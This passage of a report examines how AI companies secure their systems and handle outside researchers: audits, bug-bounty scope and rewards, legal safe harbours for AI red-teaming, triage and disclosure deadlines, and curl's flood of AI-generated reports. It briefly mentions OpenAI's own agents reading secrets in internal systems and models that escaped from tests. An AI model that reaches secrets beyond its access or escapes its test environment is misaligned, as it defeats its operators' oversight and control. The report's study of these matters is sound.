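OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this on internal tests and expert judgement. A model with such capabilities is worth more to a thief, so its weights need better protection. OpenAI also has to protect itself from the model, since its own agents had read secrets in its internal systems a month earlier.

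Two-party control is a sensible defence against a dishonest employee or a single stolen account, if it applies everywhere the weights are stored. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped the group that used Mythos, because they used the model but, as far as anyone knows, didn't copy it. Bounty hunters can't test the control, since Anthropic's rules exclude insiders and physical break-ins. The public evidence that it works is therefore mostly Anthropic's own statements and the lack of any known theft. The lack of a known theft is weak evidence, because a foreign intelligence service that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

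The eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters is a reason not to assume that a protection works just because a company has announced it. But the public knows about the lapse because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report, and a framework that makes a company publish its failures is valuable. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months and says that independent outsiders review them.

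### What an audit can establish

Companies usually use audits to show customers that an outsider has examined their security. The two best-known are ISO 27001 and SOC 2. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses measures to deal with them and reviews whether those measures work. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines the company's security measures against published criteria. A Type 1 report covers whether the measures were well designed on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

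Both kinds of audit are good at detecting a company that has no process at all. An auditor would have asked how Microsoft replaced its signing keys, for example, and might have noticed that it had stopped doing so in 2021. But neither requires the auditor to try everything an attacker would, and the company decides which of its systems the audit will cover.

Auditors also work from samples. Suppose two of a company's 5,000 laptops lack an important security setting. An auditor who inspects 25 at random has about a 1% chance of picking either one. The company could truthfully publish a clean report, and an attacker who sent a malicious file to all 5,000 employees could still get in through those two laptops.

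Anthropic holds a certificate for a third standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation governs its development and use of AI, including who is responsible for managing risks. It is easy to mistake for a security certificate, but a company could govern its AI well and still have a serious flaw in its login page. Anthropic also says that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity, and makes the resulting documents available through its Trust Center. Customers should check these documents for the systems and dates covered and any failures the auditor recorded, since the standard's name doesn't include this information.

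Anthropic similarly requires suppliers that store or process its data to have a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certificates. It described these terms in July 2026, three months after people got into Mythos, apparently through a supplier's environment. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether that supplier had met the terms. Even if the supplier had, audits do little to stop a contractor from misusing a login they were legitimately given.

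### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic lists several independent organisations that test its models, including the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and the non-profit METR. They mostly test what the models can do and whether they behave safely, so their work is not evidence that Anthropic's servers are hard to break into.

The most detailed outside evidence about the companies' own systems still comes from researchers who found a way in and published it. BeyondTrust, Parameter and Hacktron chose their own targets, and OpenAI confirmed or fixed what they reported. Their findings are reliable evidence of particular flaws but cover only a small part of the company. Audits cover far more, but they seldom describe how an attack would work, and the company pays for them.

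In its investigation of Microsoft, the Cyber Safety Review Board explained one attack in detail and also examined the company's wider practices. But the Board investigated only after the hackers had done their damage.

AI companies could provide some of the same evidence without waiting for a disaster. OpenAI, for example, could publish how many of SpecterOps' simulated intrusions its staff noticed, and how quickly, without revealing how the attacks worked.

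## Rules for researchers: scope, legal protection and pay

A company can keep its simulated intrusions private, but it has to publish its rules for outside researchers, so anyone can assess them. The rules set out what researchers may test, what legal protection they get, when they may publish and how much they could earn. Bad rules can deter researchers from reporting flaws they have already found. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, cite a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers. Nearly a quarter had not reported a flaw because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble.

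### Scope

A company limits the scope of its bug bounty so that researchers don't disrupt its services or attack systems it doesn't own. Attackers ignore these limits. They "don't care who owns the code they try to exploit", according to Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025).

Microsoft used to define a separate scope for each product. In December 2025 it put all its online services in scope by default, including new ones from the day of release, and began paying for critical flaws in the third-party code those services depend on.

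A good policy limits which systems researchers may test but still invites reports of serious flaws elsewhere. If it lists a few websites and adds only, "Everything else is out of scope," a researcher who stumbles on a serious flaw in another system can't tell whether the company would welcome the report or sue them. Clearer wording would be, "Test only the systems on this list. If you find a weakness anywhere else that could harm our users, please tell us." Anthropic, for example, forbids researchers to exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists, but asks them to report any data they see by accident.

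Suppliers' systems are harder to deal with when they share the company's login, as OpenAI's excluded help forum did. OpenAI couldn't authorise attacks on Discourse's server, but it could have invited researchers to test OpenAI's side of the connection. A researcher could have logged in to the forum with her own account and checked whether the resulting token opened anything in ChatGPT that it shouldn't. That might have revealed the login flaw without anyone breaking into the forum. A company can also direct researchers to the supplier's own disclosure programme, or ask the supplier for permission to test when it signs the contract.

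A broad scope means more reports to read, many of them about trivial problems. Examples of what is excluded help to keep these out. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its safety bounty if they only make a model rude or repeat information easily found with a search engine. Such examples are much more useful to a researcher than "low-impact issues are excluded". When Longpre and colleagues compared reporting systems for FLARE-AI, they found that the scope was often unclear even after a careful reading.

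Adding new systems can also keep an old programme useful. In Sridhar and Ng's data, programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, a large drop given that the median programme received only four.

### What a safe harbour can promise

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates similar risks for people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted material.

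A company can promise not to sue researchers, state that it authorises their research, and waive any terms of service that forbid it. The company can't stop a supplier from suing or tell prosecutors what to do. But if someone else sues, it can say publicly that the researcher followed its rules.

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice reduced the criminal risk by directing federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify. Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough on its own for a charge. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA, and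 inform the deputy attorney general if they want to go against its advice.

The policy has no effect on civil lawsuits, as JD Supra points out. It also doesn't bind state or foreign prosecutors, and the department could withdraw it. Researchers therefore still need a promise from the company.

Anthropic's promise applies only if the researcher made a good-faith effort "in our sole determination". This wording is weak because a company embarrassed by a report could decide afterwards that the researcher had acted in bad faith. Anthropic softens it by saying that it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules, but one of those rules is to comply with all applicable laws. Whether research is legal under the CFAA can depend on whether Anthropic authorised it, and the policy no longer says that the research is authorised.

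IBM (2025) closely follows the Justice Department's definition of good faith but adds IBM to the list of those researchers must avoid harming. An accurate report could harm IBM's reputation, so a company that uses this wording should make clear that bad publicity doesn't count as harm.

HackerOne recommends stronger terms, under which protection applies by default, before a researcher has agreed to anything, and the company can't withdraw it later. If the two sides disagree about good faith, HackerOne says they should look to common practice in security research. It also argues that clear authorisation helps companies, because it may distinguish research from a data breach that privacy law would require them to report. HackerOne has a commercial interest in spreading its standard terms, but they would be good for researchers whichever platform a company used.

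### Research on models and the risk of losing an account

People who study a company's model usually need an account, and a promise not to sue doesn't stop the company from closing it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator copied existing work. These suspensions came without refunds, which could quickly cost users hundreds of dollars.

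This evidence came from the researchers' own experience and informal discussions with colleagues. It shows that companies suspended researchers, but not how often, and it leaves out people who were too worried to begin.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would cover research into both conventional security flaws and any model behaviour that the usage policy forbids. A "technical safe harbour" would commit the company to making all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, hearing appeals openly and restoring accounts it had closed by mistake. Universities and non-profits could also approve researchers, so that a company's critics wouldn't depend on its goodwill for access. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety.

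A criminal could claim to be a researcher. The proposal therefore bases protection on conduct, such as reporting promptly and avoiding harm, on the reasoning that a criminal would fail this test in a later investigation. This works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a company has to decide quickly whether to cut off somebody who is asking a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous. For such subjects, it is safer to approve researchers in advance, as Anthropic does for its biological-jailbreak bounty. For most other subjects, a fast appeal should be enough.

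Researchers in Anthropic's conventional bug bounty must register with a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their username, which lets Anthropic recognise them. This could help staff avoid suspending them by mistake, although Anthropic makes no promise about accounts in its policy.

HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January, a standard text that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI testing as authorised, refrains from legal action, exempts researchers from some restrictive terms of service, and supports them if a third party makes a claim. The text covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. Adopting it doesn't change the programme's scope, so a company could display HackerOne's badge and still refuse reports of jailbreaks.

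### Publication rights

When researchers publish a flaw, customers can judge the danger, other companies can look for the same mistake, and outsiders can check the fix. A non-disclosure agreement can prevent all of this and hide the unfixed flaws that Moussouris warned about. Secrecy also hurts the company. Sridhar and Ng note that researchers take much more interest in companies that start publishing the flaws found through HackerOne.

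The worst wording lets the company block disclosure indefinitely. OpenAI's original bounty rules required researchers to keep details "confidential until authorized for release by OpenAI's security team", according to Fortune (2023). Anthropic's rule that researchers must wait for its written notice is little better, because a researcher who never got a reply would have to stay silent forever.

A fair policy sets a date after which researchers may publish. The model rules that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues drafted in 2024 keep details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company could write: "You may publish once we have fixed the flaw, or 90 days after your report, whichever comes first. If we need longer, we will explain why and suggest a new date."

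A company has a good reason to ask a researcher to wait longer before publishing if customers are still installing the fix or if other companies' products have the same flaw. It may also need to keep some details secret permanently, such as users' private data or a jailbreak that could help someone make a weapon. Even then, it can usually let the researcher publish what kind of flaw it was, whom it affected and how long the fix took.

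### How companies set rewards

Most bounties set rewards by the severity of the flaw and the importance of the system it affects. Google's top tier of systems, Tier 0, covers domains with global impact, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). Google's reviewers rate severity separately, because a severe attack may affect an unimportant system. They then adjust the payment for the quality of the report and any limits on the attack.

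Researchers want to know reward amounts in advance. In the survey behind *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), participants ranked both the size of rewards and the table linking them to severity highly. "We pay at our discretion" is therefore poor wording. A good policy gives a range for each combination of severity and asset, with examples.

Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, calculated average payments from 3,000 reports disclosed on HackerOne up to January 2019:

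| Severity | Share of reports | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8.5% | $7,924 |
| High | 19.6% | $2,610 |
| Medium | 33.5% | $786 |
| Low | 28.8% | $225 |
| None | 9.6% | $0 |

### Whether higher rewards bring more reports

Sridhar and Ng examined more than 50,000 valid reports on HackerOne and estimated an elasticity of supply of 0.1 to 0.2, meaning that a 10% rise in rewards would bring only 1% to 2% more reports. In one version of their model, raising rewards by 1% brought about 0.008 more reports a month, which is an increase of 0.2% for a programme that receives four a month.

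Sridhar and Ng conclude that researchers care mostly about things other than money, such as experience, reputation and doing good. But in the 2023 survey, bug hunters overwhelmingly rated reputation among the least important motivators. Another explanation is that higher rewards improve the quality of reports rather than their number. Sridhar and Ng couldn't measure severity, and admit that this probably made their estimate too low. Ng also worked for HackerOne, which benefits if companies with small budgets believe bounties will work for them.

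Google provided a better test in July 2024, when it raised its maximum reward for Tier 0 flaws from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the next six months with the previous 18. The total number of flaws rose by about 37%, but the response varied greatly by type:

| Type of flaw | Extra flaws a month | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
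| Tier 0 | 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| Exceptionally good reports | 3.2 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |

The Tier 0 estimate is very uncertain, because it rests on only about 18 extra flaws over six months. But Google programmes that hadn't changed their rewards saw no significant increase, which supports the view that the money caused it. Google didn't attract more new researchers than before, but its experienced researchers turned to more valuable targets, and a few of the newcomers were very productive. Some of them may have left other companies' bounty programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained.

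Higher rewards thus seem most useful for drawing skilled people to important systems, and a company should raise them most for flaws that could expose private data or source code. OpenAI's large reward increase in November 2026 may well bring in more reports of serious flaws even if its code gets no worse, so outsiders should not treat a higher count alone as evidence of weaker security.

### The cost compared with hiring engineers

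Walshe and Simpson calculated that the average HackerOne programme paid out $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year. That was more than the first-year cost of hiring one software engineer in London, about $65,000, but less than the cost of hiring two. A company running such a programme could expect 156 valid reports a year, about 13 of them critical.

These figures understate the cost of bounties because, as Sridhar and Ng point out, they leave out platform fees and the time staff spend sorting reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security* cites a study which found that only 4% to 5% of reports to the public bounties of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. At 4.5%, a company would have to read about 3,500 reports to find 156 valid ones, which would take one person roughly a year at half an hour per report. Mårten Mickos, then HackerOne's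 chief executive, called the study unrepresentative, but it predates the flood of worthless AI-written reports that Wang and colleagues describe in 2025.

Walshe and Simpson also didn't measure how many flaws an engineer would find or prevent. Bounty hunters and engineers do different jobs, since a bounty hunter may discover that a login system trusts a forum too much, but only the company's engineers can redesign the system. Walshe and Simpson recommend bounties as an addition to other security work.

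### Why companies needn't match exploit brokers

Exploit brokers buy working attacks and sell them to customers, such as governments, who want to use them in secret. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites evidence that underground markets pay at least as much for exploits as legitimate buyers do. A company can't expect to outbid a broker, who could double an offer whenever the company did. A government may be able to use one exploit for years, whereas a company that buys the same flaw fixes it and then has to pay for the next one.

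But a broker wants a reliable attack that will stay secret, while a company will accept harmless demonstrations of flaws, including many that no broker would buy. The company can also offer legal protection and public credit. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, a summary of work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that the market is "not controlled by price alone". It recommends rewarding better tools for finding flaws, which would deplete attackers' stock of secret flaws more efficiently.

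*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) presents an economic model in which the best reward for a severe flaw rises with the cost of a breach and with what attackers could gain, but falls if researchers also earn a reputation from their reports. A company that forbids publication limits the reputation they can earn, so it should expect to pay more.

Legal protection and credit won't persuade everyone who finds a flaw to report it. A foreign state could offer far more than any bounty for a way to steal a frontier model's weights, and somebody might accept. A company has to protect its weights on the assumption that some people will never report the flaws they find.

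### Paying for access or for the flaw

OpenAI paid rootxharsh and colleagues $6,500 for its login flaw, not for the access to internal code that they gained with it. A reward based on that access would probably have been much larger. It would also have reflected the danger better, because attackers combine flaws too, and the harm depends on what they reach.

Paying for each flaw is more predictable than paying for the access gained, and it encourages researchers to report at once. If the reward depended on access, they might save up small flaws to combine them, or explore private systems to increase their payment. Anthropic asks for one flaw per report unless the researcher needs several to demonstrate the impact.

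A company can get most of both benefits by asking researchers to stop as soon as they have proved a flaw exists. Its engineers then work out what an attacker could have reached, and the company bases the payment on that. Researchers have to trust this assessment, so the company should explain it when it pays. It should also pay again for a report that shows how to bypass a fix.

### What to build first

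A company should start with an unpaid reporting channel, since some people will find flaws whether or not it offers money. CISA's 2020 directive to US federal agencies, which didn't require them to pay anyone, is a good minimum. Each agency had to publish a policy stating which systems it covered, which tests it allowed, how to send a report and when to expect a reply. Agencies also had to accept anonymous reports and promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. They could ask researchers to delay publication only for a reasonable, limited time. Anthropic's rule that researchers must wait for its written confirmation would not have met this standard.

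The company then needs enough people to fix the flaws that researchers report. The delivery company Postmates paid for 75 flaws in the first week of its bounty, according to Walshe and Simpson. A team that fixed five a week would have needed 15 weeks to fix them all. Meanwhile, other researchers would have found the same flaws and earned nothing, which could drive them away.

A company should also look for the easy flaws itself. In a survey described in The Parallax's *Survey says*, a large majority of respondents said they had released code before testing for known kinds of flaws or fixing them. More than a third relied on bounties to catch flaws after release. Chris Wysopal, who discussed the findings, co-founded a software-testing company, which gains if companies test more before release, but paying strangers to find what a routine test would reveal still makes little sense.

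The first bounty should be private, open only to a small number of invited researchers. Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes attract 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones, but about ten times as many invalid reports. The study that Infosecurity Magazine cites argues for keeping bounties private and designing them for the best researchers. That would save staff time, but the company would be choosing its own critics and would miss talented researchers it didn't know. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues describe a strong impression among AI researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its programmes. A company should therefore open its bounty to everyone once its staff can handle the volume of reports, and keep the unpaid channel open throughout.

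### A checklist for any policy page

Readers can use these questions to assess any company's policy. The first nine apply whether or not the company pays for reports, and a "no" to any of them is a more serious flaw than a small reward.

1. Can anyone find out where to send a report without logging in?
2. Does the company accept reports of any flaw that could seriously harm its users, even in a supplier's system?
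3. Does it say clearly which tests it allows and forbids?
4. Does it authorise good-faith research, and do more than promise not to sue?
5. Does it judge good faith by an outside standard, without reserving the decision for itself?
6. Does it protect researchers' accounts, or at least offer a quick appeal?
7. Can researchers publish after a fixed period, even if the company never replies?
8. Can they privately warn other companies that have the same flaw?
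9. Does it explain where to report dangerous model behaviour, and which kinds it wants to hear about?
10. If it pays, does it publish a range of rewards for each severity and type of system?
11. Does it base the reward on what an attacker could have reached, without requiring the researcher to go there?

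## After a report arrives: triage, repair and publication

A company could answer yes to all eleven questions and still leave reports unread for months. Outsiders see the policy page and sometimes an advisory, but seldom the work in between, which determines whether a report makes anyone safer. Ines's report went through that process smoothly, but real reports can run into problems at every step.

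### From report to advisory

An analyst first tries to reproduce the flaw. With ordinary code, this usually settles whether the flaw is real, but with a model it may not. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026), an independent researcher, describes telling OpenAI that ChatGPT had leaked other users' health and personal data. But a model can invent a convincing medical record, and only OpenAI could check whether the people and the data existed. Uzonyi calls the first handling of the report a triage failure. Reviewers later reopened the case and gave it top priority, and OpenAI paid $2,000.

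The analyst then searches for earlier reports of the same flaw. Two reports may describe different ways to exploit one flaw. If the analyst closes the second as a duplicate, the fix may block only the first method and leave the other open. It is safer to test the second report's proof of concept on the repaired product before closing that report.

The company next ranks the flaws. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method from Carnegie Mellon University, provides a decision tree for choosing what to do about a flaw, which a CVSS score does not. Analysts at a software maker assess whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how useful it would be to an attacker, how much control it gives and whether people could get hurt. Their answers lead to one of four decisions: put the fix off, include it in the next scheduled update, release it early, or stop all other work to fix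 the flaw.

With SSVC, the company might schedule Ines's fix for the next update while nobody was exploiting the flaw, then rush it out after the first attack. The reasons for each decision are also easy to check. But a team with 50 "scheduled" fixes still has to choose which to do first, and two analysts may disagree about how useful a flaw is to an attacker.

The developers of curl, a free program and code library for transferring data, use neither method. They rate flaws low, medium, high or critical. Curl has about thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the developers released a new version a few weeks early in October 2026 because of one high-severity flaw.

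Reporters can dispute such judgements. In February 2026 a reporter appealed to MITRE, which helps run the CVE Program, because curl had treated their report as an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before agreeing with curl in June.

While developers work on a fix, the company should contain the flaw. If the affected feature runs on the company's own servers, it can switch the feature off. It can't do that for copies of a coding assistant on other people's machines, so it may have to warn users before a fix exists.

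The developers also need to look for other flaws with the same root cause, and curl's repeated problems with trailing dots show how long this can take. A web address may end with a dot, and code that compares addresses can easily mishandle it. In June 2026 curl fixed at least three more of these flaws. One could have let a website set a cookie for every address ending in "co.uk", because the check for such shared endings failed when a dot followed them. Stenberg had written about earlier dot problems and expects more. For numerical addresses, curl now removes a single final dot before the rest of the program sees the address, which also protects code that nobody has checked.

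Developers can then turn the reporter's proof into an automated test that runs whenever someone changes the code. Without this test, a later change may undo the fix. Stone found that this had happened with some of the zero-days she studied.

Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that each time curl announces a fix, "an army of AI-using researchers" looks for anything it missed and for similar mistakes. Attackers can do the same with any published fix, so a company should search for variants of the flaw before it publishes.

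### Measures worth publishing

A company could publish a figure for each of these steps, though it could also manipulate every one of them:

| Step | Measure | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Share of rejected reports that it later accepted | Make appeals difficult |
| Remove duplicates | Share closed as duplicates, with the age of the original report | Close new variants as duplicates |
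| Rank | Share of reports whose severity it lowered | Publish only the final ratings |
| Contain | Median time from the first report to the end of the danger | Start the clock when staff confirm the flaw |
| Repair | Median and 90th-percentile repair times | Reclassify slow cases as harmless |
| Search for the root cause | Share of flaws traced to a root cause it already knew | Define each cause so narrowly that none recurs |
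| Add a test | Share of fixed flaws that it had to reopen | Record a failed fix as a new flaw |
| Publish | Share of fixed flaws with a public account | Publish the minor ones and omit the worst |

Suppose a company fixes 100 flaws in a year: 60 in 3 days each, 25 in 20 days and 15 in 200 days. Its median repair time is 3 days, which hides the slow cases. The 90th percentile, the time within which it fixed 90% of the flaws, is 200 days. If the company reclassified the 15 slowest as harmless and stopped counting them, the 90th percentile would fall to 20 days, although no repair had been faster. Adding 100 trivial flaws that staff fixed in a day would have the same effect. Separate figures for each severity level, with a count of the cases removed, would make both changes easier to notice.

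Letting outsiders read the reports is a stronger check. Anyone can now follow how curl's developers judge reports of minor flaws and can object to a verdict. An AI company couldn't publish reports that contain customers' data, but it could let an auditor read a sample of the reports it rejected.

### How long to wait before publishing

A finder can press a slow company to act by setting a date for publication. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls for publication 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are exploiting the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a standard, as a flaw in the design of MCP might.

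Google's Project Zero team gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. A maker that needs up to 14 more days to finish a fix may get an extension, but a flaw that attackers are already exploiting gets only seven days. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting makers choose the publication date, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came.

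Makers met Project Zero's deadline, including extensions, for 96.9% of the 1,927 flaws the team counted between February 2015 and July 2025. The team acknowledges that some makers may have done so by putting its reports ahead of other people's. A company couldn't give every report that priority if all finders set deadlines.

Project Zero disputes the objection that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. It says that a typical report describes only one part of a working attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. CERT/CC argues that if no responsible body publishes flaws, frustrated finders feel they have to do it themselves to force companies to act.

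AI has weakened Project Zero's answer. Models such as Mythos Preview can write working exploits, so an attacker may now need much less skill to use a published description. But AI also makes it more likely that an attacker has already found the flaw, and secrecy protects users less if one has. Both changes favour a short deadline for flaws on an AI company's own servers, where one fix protects everybody. For software that thousands of other organisations have to update, publishing before a fix exists is harder to defend than it was in 2019.

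In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report about a week after sending it. The announcement includes the maker, the product and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), a member of the team, explains that a chip maker may finish a fix long before phone makers include it in their updates, and that phone makers who see an early notice know to ask for the fix. Willis concedes that the notices may bring unwelcome attention to a maker when no other company needs to act on the flaw, as would be the case for most flaws in ChatGPT. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero listed several reports sent to Apple on 30 October, with deadlines in January.

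### Repairs that nobody hears about

The main purpose of an advisory is to get users to install a fix. When a company fixes its own servers, users have nothing to install, and an announcement may bring bad headlines, lawsuits and questions from regulators. Many companies therefore say nothing, and flaws on OpenAI's servers seldom get a CVE record.

There is a respectable argument for publishing a plain notice instead of a CVE record when a server flaw no longer exists. Stenberg points out that every CVE record for curl makes work for security teams all over the world, and he thinks developers should take that into account. A record of a flaw that is already gone could waste some of those teams' time. A public notice is still needed because people whose chats or keys were exposed may have to change passwords or warn others.

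Silence also distorts comparisons between companies, as it did with the models that escaped from tests. Some customers might leave a company that discloses its flaws for one that fixed just as many but said nothing, so each company has a reason to keep quiet while the others do. If all of them had to publish yearly totals of flaws by severity, with how long each flaw had existed and whether anyone had exploited it, disclosure would be much less of a disadvantage.

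*About this dashboard* describes how Anthropic handles flaws in other people's software. While a flaw is still secret, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the flaw's full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is the same. A company could use the same technique for flaws in its own servers. It then couldn't quietly rewrite an embarrassing entry, though it could still leave one out.

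### What European law requires

Until recently, companies' approaches to disclosure were mainly voluntary, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026. They cover manufacturers of "products with digital elements" sold in the EU, including devices, apps and computer programs. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adds that stewards of open-source software must also report, to the extent that they help develop such products.

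Manufacturers must report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives these deadlines, the first two of which run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem:

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
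|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Full notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | One month |

The EU kept the start date and deadlines it had set when it adopted the Act in 2024. Reports go to ENISA and to a national response team, which shares them with its counterparts in other countries. The team may delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances, and in December 2025 the European Commission adopted more detailed conditions for such delays. The Act generally applies from 11 December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery.

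Codex and other tools that people install are products under the Act. The servers behind an installed app can count as part of the product, but the Act generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website. Companies will therefore continue to fix many cloud flaws without announcing the repairs.

The duty also depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. Ines tested hers on her own machine, so her report wouldn't trigger it, and neither would most reports from bounty hunters. A company that barely monitors its products will seldom have such evidence, so it will have little to report. The number of reports a company makes under the Act could therefore mislead people in the same way as the number of flaws.

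### What happened to curl

Deadlines don't help much if nobody has time to read the reports. Between April 2019 and January 2026, curl's bug bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. Many reporters had relied on AI models that invented flaws. When maintainers asked such a reporter a question, they were often talking to "a proxy for a bot", in the words of LWN's account of a talk by Stenberg.

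Stenberg ended curl's bounty on 31 January 2026, hoping people would stop sending invented flaws if they couldn't earn money from them. He also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, but GitHub lacked features curl needed, so he moved it back in March without restoring the rewards. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, yet 15% to 16% of them now described real vulnerabilities.

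The end of the bounty probably doesn't explain this improvement. Stenberg wrote that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed", and developers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Other open-source bounties, such as those for Ruby and Node, kept paying through 2025 without a surge like curl's. So curl's experience only weakly suggests that rewards cause false reports. It is good evidence that a famous project will get plenty of reports without paying for them.

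Better reports did not reduce the workload. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg writes in *The pressure* that he spends almost all his days on them. If each took four hours to check, seven reports a week would take 28 hours, and about six of the seven would turn out not to be vulnerabilities.

The developers stopped accepting reports for all of July. They feared a flood when they reopened, but received only seven reports in the first week, one of which described a real flaw, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he can't yet know whether attackers took advantage of it. Overworked maintainers of free software are entitled to a month off, but an AI company with paying customers and a security team should keep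 accepting reports all year.

The relief didn't last, and on 26 October curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that anyone could help with them. It keeps only the more serious ones private. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

On 5 November the curl project received reports of 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service it had asked to join. Its developers confirmed five, all low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it was meant to remove.

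Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. But a researcher at Anthropic had used the same scanner to find the high-severity flaw that made curl release its October version early. The flaw could have let a malicious server run code on a victim's machine, although Stenberg thinks an attack would have been extremely difficult. An occasional discovery like that makes the burden of the other reports easier to justify.

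### Anthropic's 5,087 reports

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
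| Reported to maintainers after that check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The 12% depends heavily on how recent the reports are, so it could mean that maintainers are overwhelmed, but it doesn't have to. Suppose that maintainers fixed every flaw exactly six months after hearing about it, and that the total number of reports doubled every two months. Only an eighth of the reports would be more than six months old, so the dashboard would show 12.5% fixed even though maintainers were ignoring none of them. It would show the same figure if they had fixed an eighth of the flaws immediately and ignored the rest. The share fixed among reports at least 90 days old would be much more informative.

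Both numbers behind the 12% are also uncertain. Anthropic counts only the fixes it knows about, and maintainers sometimes release a fix without an advisory. The 5,087 probably includes some false alarms, since most of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic lowered this total in November after discovering that many of its findings duplicated one another.

Maintainers also don't necessarily want to fix everything that Anthropic considers a flaw. The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they checked to be real, while curl's developers accepted only 11% of their 45 findings as vulnerabilities. The firms and the developers were applying different standards. Curl's developers agreed that 41 of the 45 (91%) described genuine problems, but thought most of them too harmless to count as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's 94% also includes flaws that maintainers are unlikely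 to fix.

The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real flaws that it and the firms haven't had the capacity to report. Even with six firms helping, its models find flaws faster than people can check and report them.

### OpenAI's five-stage plan

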